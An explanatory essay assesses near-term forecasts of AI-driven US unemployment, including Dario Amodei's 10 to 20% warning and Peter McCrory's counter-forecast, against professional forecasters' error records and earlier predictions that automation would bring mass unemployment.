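# How reliable are near-term forecasts of AI-driven unemployment?

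## What has been forecast, and what would make it right or wrong

A forecast of AI-driven unemployment is a prediction of how many people will be out of work by some date because AI does what they used to do. The best known comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told the news outlet Axios in May 2025 that within one to five years, half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear because of AI and the unemployment rate could reach 10 to 20%. The Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, presented this as a warning to the US government, so the figure presumably refers to the United States.

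No such rise has occurred so far. US unemployment was 4.0% (6.9 million people) in November 2026, down from 4.5% (7.8 million) a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The near end of Amodei's range, one year, passed in May 2026, during a period when the rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3%. The far end is May 2030, about three and a half years away. With a labour force of roughly 170 million, a rate of 10% would mean some 17 million unemployed people, 10 million more than now, and 20% would mean 34 million.

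Professional economic forecasters expect unemployment to change little over the coming year. The panel that the Philadelphia Fed surveys each quarter expects it to average 4.3% in 2027, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5%. These forecasts can also be wrong, and the 2027 figures don't cover most of the time left in Amodei's window.

### Amodei's later statements

The figure of 10 to 20% is less firmly Amodei's own than its fame suggests, because the Axios column gives it as the reporters' paraphrase. His closest quoted words describe a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". About 41% of Americans aged 16 and over already had no job in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), but that includes retired people, students and parents at home. Amodei must have meant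 20% of the people who want to work, which is closer to what the unemployment rate measures.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the claim about entry-level jobs and the span of one to five years, but gave no unemployment rate. He had said in the interview that AI would "wipe out" these jobs, but in the essay he wrote in one passage that it could "displace" them and in another that they were "being disrupted". Displacement means that a person loses a job because its work is no longer needed, whereas a disrupted job may only change. Amodei also agreed with critics that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

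The essay argues that a new technology usually takes over parts of a job first, which makes workers more productive and raises their pay. Later it takes over nearly the whole job, and workers move elsewhere. This happened in American farming, where 90% of the population lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few per cent do now. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, because he thinks it is improving faster than people can retrain. He also argues that AI covers so much of human thinking that it exposes the jobs displaced workers would normally turn to. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law calls for much the same general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could once have tried the others. AI also seems to move from weaker to stronger performance across many fields at once, he adds, which would hit people of lower ability whichever field they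 moved to. Earlier machines left gaps for people to fill, but AI's gaps tend to close within months because developers look for them and train the next model to fill them. Amodei allowed as much as five years because companies are slow to adopt AI.

Amodei's tone softened in May 2026, when he said at a press briefing in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century economist's observation that more efficient steam engines raised the demand for coal. The remark looks more like a change of emphasis than the change of story that Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The January essay has the same arithmetic in the middle stage of its farming example, before machines take over the rest. Amodei also said at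 the briefing that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still strain the economy into a "big disruption".

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI causes "significant enduring job loss", but gave no number or date. This is a different claim from a spike in unemployment, and in one way a stronger one, because the loss would have to last. Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with one set of measures for unemployment of about 5% and another for about 10%. Those levels are policy triggers rather than forecasts, and the company wrote that it "cannot say how much" displacement to expect.

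Over thirteen months, Amodei dropped first the unemployment rate and then the deadline from the forecast. Amodei has not withdrawn either, but each restatement has left critics less to check. This may have an innocent explanation, since Amodei says the warnings are meant to give governments and firms time to respond, and prompting action doesn't require a precise number. But it makes the forecast hard to score, because if the warnings led governments and firms to prevent the job losses, the forecast would look wrong.

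### The counter-forecast from Anthropic's own economist

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in an essay on X, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the reasons in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Workers whose jobs contain many of the tasks that people use Claude to automate had fared no worse on unemployment than other workers. McCrory also described AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones, so no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles. The only sign of trouble McCrory reported was weaker hiring of young workers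 in the jobs most exposed to AI.

This nearly contradicts Amodei on the mechanism, since a general substitute for human labour ought to have some visible effect on unemployment among the workers it replaces. But the numbers in both forecasts could still turn out right. McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, and unemployment could stay flat through the first date and climb steeply before the second.

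McCrory co-wrote a working paper that models such a path, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). It traces three possible courses for the US economy to 2030, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. In the mildest, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate. Unemployment ends at 4.6% in the middle scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). It reaches nearly 12% only if AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, adds that this would probably require self-improving AI systems and rapid adoption.

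Even the extreme scenario lands near the bottom of Amodei's range, which is limited evidence against the upper half of that range. The model leaves out business cycles and the further job losses that follow when people who lose their jobs spend less, and both could push unemployment higher. Korinek and colleagues also state that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them, so the 12% is not a forecast by Anthropic.

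### What the unemployment rate counts

All these numbers refer to the unemployment rate, which has a narrow definition. Each month the US Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, asking what each person aged 16 or over did during one particular week, usually the one containing the 12th. Anyone who did any paid work that week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had made a specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks. (People whose employer has laid them off but expects to recall them need not have looked.) Claiming unemployment benefit makes no difference. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed, and the labour force includes only the employed and the unemployed.

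A person who gives up looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in October 2026, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, compared with 7.1 million counted as unemployed. Counting the first group as unemployed, and so as part of the labour force, would have raised that month's rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%.

The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point in November, a change too small to mean much in a sample survey. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, pointed out that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The number of unemployed people dropped by roughly the same amount, so the number in work hardly moved. This may have had nothing to do with AI. Bill Adams, a bank economist whom Carbonaro quoted, pointed to an ageing workforce and to immigration.

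The same arithmetic could hide a large shock. Suppose AI displaced 10 million Americans tomorrow and none of them found other work. If all of them kept looking, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0% to 9.9%. If half gave up, it would reach only 7.2%. If all gave up, it would be 4.3%, almost unchanged, but the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, would fall from about 62% to 58%. In its policy framework, Anthropic makes unemployment the main trigger but asks governments to watch participation, wages and underemployment too. The unemployment rate would also miss a junior lawyer who loses a post and picks up a few hours of delivery work, because that person still counts as employed.

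Amodei's forecast could thus fail on the official unemployment rate even if much of what he fears came about. That is a reason to add a second forecast, about labor force participation, but the first should still be judged on unemployment, since that is the measure he chose.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To score a forecast, an outsider has to know the event it describes, the level that counts as a hit, the deadline, and how likely the forecaster thought the event was. If the forecast is about AI, they also have to know whether AI must be the cause. Neither Amodei's forecast nor McCrory's includes all of this.

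| | Amodei, May 2025 | McCrory, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and a rise in unemployment | A rise in unemployment |
| Threshold | 10 to 20% | "Noticeably higher" than about 4.2% |
| Date | One to five years, so May 2030 at the latest | One year, so July 2027 |
| Probability | "Could" | "I don't expect" |
| Must AI be the cause? | Yes, by implication | Yes, explicitly |

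Amodei's forecast does best on threshold and date. An unemployment rate of 10% is a clear threshold, well above the current rate, and five years is a definite limit, although someone could argue that the January 2026 essay restarted the five-year period and moved its end to January 2031. The claim about entry-level white-collar jobs is much harder to check, because official statistics have no category for them and because "wipe out", "displace" and "disrupt" would each give a different count.

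Even a forecast of the unemployment rate alone needs to name the data release that will settle it, because the figures can be revised. The economics blog Calculated Risk (2025), in *November Employment Report*, recorded the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first figure for November 2025 as 4.6%. The Bureau now puts that month at 4.5%, so a forecast of 4.6% would have been right on the first figure but wrong on the revised one. October 2025 has no figure because a government shutdown stopped the survey.

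The word "could" is the biggest obstacle to judging Amodei's forecast. If unemployment is still 4% in May 2030, he can fairly reply that he only said it could rise, yet he will get the credit if it reaches 12%. A forecaster who thought the chance was 3% could have used the same word as one who thought it was 60%, though the difference would matter greatly to a government deciding how much to spend on preparation. Amodei's other phrasings don't give a probability either. "Decent possibility" is as vague as "could". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a later column in the same series, quoted a much firmer passage from the January essay, which says AI "will" disrupt jobs, but that passage doesn't include the unemployment rate. Amodei comes closest to giving odds when he offers to "bet pretty strongly", but that bet is about whether AI will follow the pattern of past technologies. Someone could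 be confident that it won't and still doubt that unemployment will reach 10%.

The weak point in McCrory's version is its condition about cause. A financial crisis or a pandemic could push unemployment to 10% without AI, so it makes sense to exclude them. But "at least not because of AI" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, since almost any rise could be blamed on something else. McCrory could address this with his method of comparing unemployment among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI with unemployment among everyone else. If he had said in advance what gap would count against him, the forecast would be testable even in a recession.

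Anyone could score Amodei's forecast if it gave, for example, a probability that the US unemployment rate, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, will be 10.0% or higher in at least one month through May 2030. Whether AI was responsible would need a separate test.

### Scoring a probability

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives the event above, unemployment reaching 10%, a 30% chance and another gives it a 2% chance. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.30², or 0.09, and the second 0.02², or 0.0004. If it does, the first scores 0.70², or 0.49, and the second 0.98², or 0.96. The second forecaster's advantage if the event does not happen is much smaller than their disadvantage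 if it does. On average, the 30% forecast earns the better score only if the true chance is above 16%, halfway between the two forecasts.

Nobody can observe the true chance of a single event, and one result proves little because a 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome. A long series of forecasts can show calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance will happen.

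Without such a series, forecasters can start with the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. As a hypothetical example, if unemployment had crossed some level in 3 of 60 comparable periods, the base rate would be 5%, and a forecaster who wanted to say 30% would have to explain the difference. Amodei's explanation is that the past cases are not comparable, because no earlier technology could do so much of what people do. He may be right, but people could have made the same argument about earlier machines. To judge how much weight it deserves, we can compare the accuracy of past forecasts that relied on it with the accuracy of forecasters who stayed close to the base rate.

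## How professional forecasters predict unemployment, and how far they miss

The fullest public record of cautious forecasting comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Philadelphia Fed, part of the US central bank, runs every quarter. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran it from 1968 until the Philadelphia Fed took over in 1990. Thirty-three forecasters took part in November 2025. Most of those named in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) work for banks, investment firms and consultancies, but several are university economists and one is from the Plastics Industry Association.

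Each forecaster predicts the unemployment rate for the current quarter and each of the next four, plus annual averages for the current year and the next three. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the median for each period. In November 2025, the median was 4.4% for that quarter and 4.5% for every quarter of 2026, falling to an average of 4.3% in 2028. By August 2026, the panel had lowered its forecasts to a median of 4.2% or 4.3% for every year through 2029, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026).

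The forecasters also assign probabilities to ten ranges of the unemployment rate for each of the four years, and they estimate the chance that the economy will shrink in each coming quarter. In August 2026 they put that chance, on average, at 13% for the current quarter and 20 to 22% for each of the next four. A shrinking economy usually brings higher unemployment, yet the median unemployment forecast stayed flat. If every forecaster sees a four-in-five chance of steady growth and a one-in-five chance of a slump, each one's best single guess is steady unemployment, so the median stays flat and leaves out the risk of a slump that they all see.

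### The size of a typical miss

Economists usually measure the accuracy of such forecasts by their root-mean-square error (RMSE). They subtract each forecast from the actual rate, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_T²) / T]

Each *e* is one error (actual minus forecast), and *T* is the number of forecasts. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. For example, three misses of 0.2 percentage points and one of 2.0 points average 0.65 points, but their RMSE is 1.0.

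An RMSE is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The simplest is a no-change forecast, which assumes that unemployment will stay at last quarter's average. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) compared the survey's forecasts with this benchmark for 1985 to 2007. The no-change column below is calculated from the ratios reported in that paper.

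| Forecast for | SPF, RMSE in points | No change, RMSE in points | SPF error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.12 | 0.21 | 58% |
| One quarter ahead | 0.25 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.36 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.47 | 0.62 | 76% |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.58 | 0.75 | 77% |

The panel beat the no-change rule at every horizon, but part of its lead comes from having newer data. The forecasters send in their answers about halfway through the quarter, when they have already seen the unemployment rate for its first month, while the no-change rule uses only the previous quarter. When Stark gave a simple statistical model the same monthly figures, the panel's errors were still smaller, but only by 15 to 21%. For economic growth, the panel's forecasts beyond the current quarter were not clearly more accurate than those of a simple equation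 that extends past growth rates. This matters for unemployment too, because a forecaster who fails to predict a recession will also miss the job losses it causes.

The bigger weakness of these figures is that they stop at the end of 2007, just before the worst rise in unemployment since the early 1980s. The typical miss of 0.58 points a year ahead therefore reflects a relatively calm period. The Philadelphia Fed posts the forecasts and outcomes in its *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, so anyone can extend the calculation.

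For a longer view, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), publishes unemployment projections with an indication of how far off they may be. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explained how the Fed calculates those margins in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. They averaged the past errors of six forecasters: the FOMC, the Fed's staff, the White House, the Congressional Budget Office, the SPF and Blue Chip, a commercial survey of economists. The Fed published the results for two overlapping periods.

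| Forecast of fourth-quarter unemployment | RMSE, 1988–2007 | RMSE, 1996–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Two years ahead | 0.83 | 1.49 |
| Three years ahead | 1.04 | 1.90 |

Moving the window forward by eight years nearly doubled the typical error at the longer horizons, mostly because the second window includes the financial crisis. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that using the later figures amounts to assuming that such a crisis comes once every twenty years. If it comes less often, the figures overstate the uncertainty. Neither column includes the pandemic.

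These errors are still large. Reifschneider and Tulip write that if unemployment is projected at 5%, nobody should be surprised to see it reach 7% or fall to 3% over the next few years. The three-year RMSE of 1.90 points was slightly larger than the standard deviation of unemployment over the same period, 1.8 points, so guessing the period's average rate every time would have been about as accurate as the professional forecasts. Nobody could have known that average in advance, so this is a harsh test, but Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that forecasts at long horizons "do not have predictive power".

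They also found almost no difference in accuracy between the forecasters. On comparable forecasts, RMSEs usually differed by only one or two tenths of a point. The forecasters tended to miss in the same direction at the same time, with correlations between their errors typically ranging from 0.85 to 0.98. Agreement among them is therefore weak confirmation. The forecasts for 2027 from the SPF panel (4.3%) and the Congressional Budget Office (4.5%) are far from independent, and the panel's 32 members don't provide 32 independent judgements either.

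### Small misses in most years, large ones in recessions

An RMSE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The Fed uses its RMSEs to draw a band around each projection. About 70% of outcomes should fall inside the band if past errors are a fair guide to future ones, forecasts don't lean high or low, and errors follow a normal distribution. The last condition implies that a large upward surprise is no more likely than a large downward one.

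The Federal Reserve data give the one-year-ahead error for every year from 1985 to 2015. The errors average only 0.01 points over those 31 years because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. Forecasters overestimated unemployment in 19 of the years, by an average of 0.6 points, and underestimated it in 12, by an average of 1.0 point. The largest overestimate was 1.4 points, for 2014, and the largest underestimate was 4.45 points, for 2009. The 2009 error alone accounts for half of the squared error over the whole period.

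The 70% rule holds up reasonably well on this record, with 24 of the 31 outcomes (77%) falling within one RMSE (1.1 points) of the forecast. But in five of the seven exceptions, unemployment was higher than forecast. A band of this kind shows fairly well how often forecasts will miss by a wide margin, but it is a poor guide to the size of the worst miss.

The underestimates also cluster around recessions. Apart from a trivial one in 1985, they all fall in 1990–1993, 2001–2003 and 2008–2011, the recessions of the period and the years just after them. In the long stretches between, nearly all the forecasts were too high. Unemployment rises quickly in a recession and takes years to fall afterwards. Forecasters who rarely predict a recession a year ahead will miss the rise, and if they then underestimate the strength of the recovery, their forecasts will be slightly too high for years. The average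 error is therefore a poor guide to next year's error unless one knows whether a recession is coming.

### From October 2007 to June 2009

The FOMC's projections during the financial crisis are an example of this kind of miss. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, in its projections of each year's fourth-quarter unemployment. A positive number means unemployment was higher than the committee expected.

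| Date of projection | Error for end of 2008 | Error for end of 2009 | Error for end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| January 2008 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| April 2008 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| June 2008 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| October 2008 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| January 2009 | – | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| April 2009 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| June 2009 | – | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In October 2007 the committee expected unemployment of a little under 5% in the last quarter of 2009, but it averaged 9.9%. The recession began two months after that projection. Through the first half of 2008 the committee raised its projection at each meeting in the table, but only by a few tenths of a point, and in June it was still 4.4 points too low. Between June and October 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the committee raised its projection by 1.8 points in one step. The June 2009 projection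 was almost exactly right, but unemployment had already passed 9% by then, so most of the rise had already happened.

The forecasting record available in October 2007 gave little indication of how wrong that projection might be. From 1988 to 2007, two-year-ahead forecasts had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.83 points, and the actual miss was six times as large. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, a miss that large would almost never happen. Even against the larger figure of 1.49 points, which economists could calculate only after the crisis, the miss was more than three times the typical error.

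After failing to predict the rise from low unemployment, the committee underestimated the later fall. In June 2012, when unemployment was high, its forecast for the end of 2014 was 1.65 percentage points too high.

### Other kinds of surprise

Forecasters also make errors outside recessions. Their one-year-ahead forecasts of unemployment were too high in each year from 1996 to 2000, by 0.5 to 1.05 percentage points and by 0.8 on average. Many of them relied on an estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, the level economists expect when the economy is neither overheating nor in a slump. In August 1996, 62% of the SPF forecasters who answered the question said they used a natural rate, and their median estimate was 5.65%. Unemployment was already near that level and seemed to have little room to fall, but it fell to about 4% in 2000, and the panel then lowered its estimate of the natural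 rate to 4.5%.

Reifschneider and Tulip mention the unexpected pick-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s as one reason forecasters made the same mistakes. The pick-up coincided with the spread of computers and the internet, and unemployment came in lower than forecasters expected. This is the only time in this record that a burst of new technology surprised them. One case can't settle how AI will affect unemployment, but it shows that forecasters can fail to foresee a technological change and still not underestimate unemployment.

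The pandemic was a shock from outside the economy, and economists can hardly be blamed for failing to forecast it. In September 2016 the FOMC's median projection for the end of 2019 was 4.6%, with a band of 2.6 to 6.6% around it in the Federal Reserve data. Unemployment averaged 3.6% in the fourth quarter of 2019, well inside the band. Two quarters later it averaged about 13%, after a monthly peak of 14.8% in April 2020. Economists judged the shock better once it had arrived. The SPF panel's median estimate of the natural rate was 4.1% in August 2020, the same as a year before, so those forecasters evidently thought the damage would pass. Unemployment was back below 4% by early 2022.

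In 2022 forecasters made the opposite mistake and were too pessimistic. The Fed was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and economists' average estimate of the chance of a recession peaked at 65%, according to a survey by the finance website Bankrate republished in My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market's 'Great Freeze'*. Fed officials expected unemployment to rise from 3.7% to 4.4% by the end of 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Fed Has a Poor Record Forecasting Joblessness Around Downturns*. It was still about 3.7% then, and there was no recession.

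A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by saying 50%. David Wilcox, a former head of the Fed's research staff, told the outlet at the time that it was "extremely difficult to predict when that regime-shift will take hold". Both the missed crisis and the false alarm are consistent with his remark, since forecasters know that unemployment sometimes jumps but have shown little ability to predict when.

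### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

In November 2025, the SPF panel's median forecast for unemployment in the last quarter of 2026 was 4.5%. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), which had 37 forecasters, reported the same median, as did the second-quarter survey, which had 33. The median dropped to 4.3% only in August, after the actual rate had fallen. Unemployment was 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November, the first two months of that quarter.

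The forecasts are for the average over the whole quarter, and the December figure is not out yet. If it matches November's, the average will be about 4.0%, making the November 2025 forecast almost half a point too high and the August 2026 forecast almost 0.3 points too high. Errors of this size are ordinary. The typical error four quarters ahead is 0.58 points by Stark's figures and 0.80 by the Fed's, and one quarter ahead it is 0.25 and 0.31 respectively. Assuming no change from the panel's 4.4% estimate for the last quarter of 2025 would have been slightly more accurate than the November 2025 forecast.

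Other forecasters leaned the same way:

- The 21 economists in the Livingston Survey, which the Philadelphia Fed runs twice a year, expected unemployment to hold steady at about 4.5% through December 2026, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Project Steady Rates of Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2025) recorded.
- In September 2026 the members of the FOMC projected average unemployment for the quarter that was about to start. November's 4.0% was below even the lowest of their projections, as McBride (2026), in *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026*, pointed out.
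- A week before the November figure came out, economists still expected 4.1%, according to Morningstar's *Unemployment Rate Seen Holding at 4.1%* (2026).

Faster growth than expected explains some of this. In November 2025 the SPF panel expected the economy to grow at an annual rate of 1.6% to 1.9% in each of the first three quarters of 2026. It grew by 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, according to McBride's figures.

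But employment must have stayed roughly flat despite faster growth. Over the year to November, the number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million while the labour force, as Rainey reported, shrank by 1 million. Had the labour force stayed the same size, with the same number of people employed, unemployment would have been about 4.6%, close to what the panel had expected. Much of the panel's error therefore came from the shrinking labour force, and the low rate is poor evidence that employers wanted more workers. In November alone, analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs, but employers cut 6,000.

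This also limits what the result can show about AI. Unemployment came in below the cautious forecasts, which counts against predictions of a quick rise. But output grew strongly while employment didn't, which could be an early effect of labour-saving technology or could equally be the result of an ageing population and lower immigration. The unemployment rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

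Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summarized the latest survey as "Continued growth, low probability of negative growth."

### What the panel's calm about AI is worth

At short horizons, forecasters mostly start from the latest data and adjust. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, studied which economic news leads them to change their short-term forecasts. The two most important releases were the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month US government debt. For forecasts of growth and unemployment, news about unemployment mattered most.

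At longer horizons, forecasts move towards the unemployment rate the forecaster considers normal. In August 2026, half of the 24 panel members who answered the question said they used a natural rate of unemployment in their forecasts, and their median estimate was 4.25%. The panel's forecast for 2029 was 4.3%. Estimates of the natural rate depend heavily on recent experience, so a forecast for 2029 largely reflects unemployment over the past few years. The estimate fell from 5.65% in 1996 to 4.5% in 2000, rose to 6.0% in the years after the financial crisis, and was down to 3.8% by 2021.

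Forecasting from the past is sensible because in most years the economy behaves much as it did the year before. Forecasters who predicted a break every time someone proposed one would be wrong far more often than the SPF panel has been. But a new cause of unemployment enters the forecast mainly after it has appeared in the data. Reifschneider and Tulip attribute the forecasters' shared errors to their common reliance on the past, which misleads them all when the economy departs from its usual behaviour.

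AI is a clear candidate for such a departure. The panel's forecast of no sharp rise in unemployment is good evidence that, as of late 2026, the standard data showed no sign of mass displacement. It is much weaker evidence that forecasters have examined the argument for mass displacement and rejected it. It also doesn't mean that they expect AI to transform the economy while sparing jobs. The August panel predicted neither the boom nor the unemployment in Amodei's scenario. It expected growth of between 2.1 and 2.4% a year through 2029, far below the scenario's 10%.

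Forecasters can depart from the data when they see a good reason. Many did in 2022, when they predicted that sharply higher interest rates would cause a recession even though unemployment was near a fifty-year low. Many also work for banks and investment firms with a strong interest in knowing what AI will do. Their decision not to raise their unemployment forecasts for 2028 and 2029 is therefore some evidence against a large AI-driven rise in those years. That evidence is limited, because interest rates had caused recessions before, so forecasters in 2022 could reason from past cases. They have no past case of AI causing mass unemployment, and few may want to predict it after the recession they expected in 2023 didn't happen.

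The panel's forecast also deserves much more weight for late 2027 than for 2029. The panel expects unemployment of about 4.3% in late 2027, and its members have usually beaten the naive alternative a year ahead, so anyone who expects 10% by then needs strong evidence. Professional forecasts for dates as far off as 2029 have explained little or none of the variation in unemployment. Most of the time left before Amodei's deadline in May 2030 falls in that later, less predictable period.

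The SPF panel is also unlikely to give much warning. In 2008, Fed forecasters made their largest revision about ten months into the recession, and in 2026 the SPF median fell only after the unemployment rate had fallen. If AI begins to displace workers on a large scale, the median forecast will probably still be near 4% at that point.

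## Predictions of mass unemployment from automation since the 1960s

Professional forecasters start from recent data and expect little change, while Amodei starts from what machines can do. Many people have predicted mass unemployment on the same basis since computers first reached offices and factories, and most of their predictions are now old enough to check.

### The Triple Revolution and the commission that answered it

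In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of writers, academics and activists including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee (1964) thought cybernation would make output almost unlimited while needing less and less human labour. Since most people get their income from a job, displaced workers would have little to spend, so firms would sell less and cut more jobs.

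The committee gave no unemployment forecast or date, and wrote that "no responsible observer" would try to describe the exact pace of automation. By its count, private industry had produced only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. Its closest thing to a checkable claim was that if automation spread to services, as many experts expected, there would be "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years.

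Official unemployment was then about 5.5%. The committee thought actual unemployment was twice as high, because the official count excludes people who have given up looking for work, and it believed most of them had left the labour force permanently. The count does have this weakness, but the committee was wrong about the trend. Unemployment fell to an average of 3.5% in 1969, and private employers added millions of jobs. The labour force participation rate rose from about 59% in 1964 to 67% in 2000, mainly because more women took paid work.

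Military spending on the Vietnam War can explain at most part of the forecast's failure. The memorandum had warned that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, which then absorbed a tenth of national output, and the war pushed military spending up. But by 2000 the military's share of the economy was far smaller and unemployment was only about 4%.

Congress set up its own commission on automation in August 1964. Only two of the fourteen members were economists, as The New York Review of Books pointed out, and the others included union leaders and the head of IBM. The result was the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), which blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. The argument is mostly arithmetic. If each hour of work produces more, and more people want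 jobs, total output has to grow fast enough to cover both. Unemployment falls only when

g > n + p − h

where *g* is the growth of output, *n* the growth of the labour force, *p* the growth of output per hour and *h* the rate at which working hours are shrinking. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, helped by a tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Machines had not become less capable in those five years, so they can't have been the main reason for the earlier unemployment.

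The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its members expected no sharp break in technical progress over the next decade, and they published a projection that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. Actual employment came within a few per cent of that, but unemployment averaged 8.5% in 1975, during a deep recession. The commission's members would not have counted this against their forecast, because they had written that any upward creep in unemployment would be "the fault of public policy". That condition made their forecast about as hard to disprove as McCrory's, which excludes any rise in unemployment that AI didn't cause.

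### Typists, microchips and horses

Many people expected office workers to be the first to lose their jobs to automation. Riche (1982) recalled in *Impact of new electronic technology* that when firms began buying computers for clerical work, people often predicted that the machines would displace large numbers of clerks. Instead, the number of clerical workers rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and their share of all employment rose from 15% to 19%.

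The fear returned during a slump, as the microprocessor made computers small and cheap enough for an ordinary desk. US unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982 because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates steeply to stop inflation. Anyone who had predicted in 1979 that microchips would push unemployment above 10% within five years would have been right about the number despite being wrong about the cause. By 1989 unemployment was down to 5.3%, though firms owned far more computers than before. Amodei's forecast could also match the unemployment rate without AI being the cause.

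Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people's role in production would shrink just as the role of horses on farms had shrunk until tractors replaced them all. He gave no date for this, but *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986), a more detailed study, concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy managed a smooth transition. Unemployment in 2000 was about 4%.

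Leontief and Duchin were right, but little of that was due to their model. It was an input-output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others and how many workers of each kind it needs. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reviewed an earlier version. In one of that version's four scenarios, Leontief and Duchin adjusted demand until there was work for all available workers, so that scenario could not have produced mass unemployment, however much work was automated. The other three required more workers than the country would have, because Leontief and Duchin allowed no productivity gains except from computers. Farming used few computers, so even in the full-employment scenario the number of farmers and farm workers grew by almost half between 1982 and 1995, after falling for decades.

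Leontief and Duchin's forecast for office work was a better test. They projected that clerical jobs would fall by 1.4% between 1982 and 1995, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 26.5%. Most of the gap came from assumptions about technology. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor saves 80% of a typist's labour, which makes each typist five times as productive. Hunt and Hunt traced that figure to a short, unsigned article in a trade magazine. Other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited had found savings of 20% to 50%. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra typing, but people tend to revise a document more often when revising is easier. Clerical employment grew, but by much less than the Bureau had projected.

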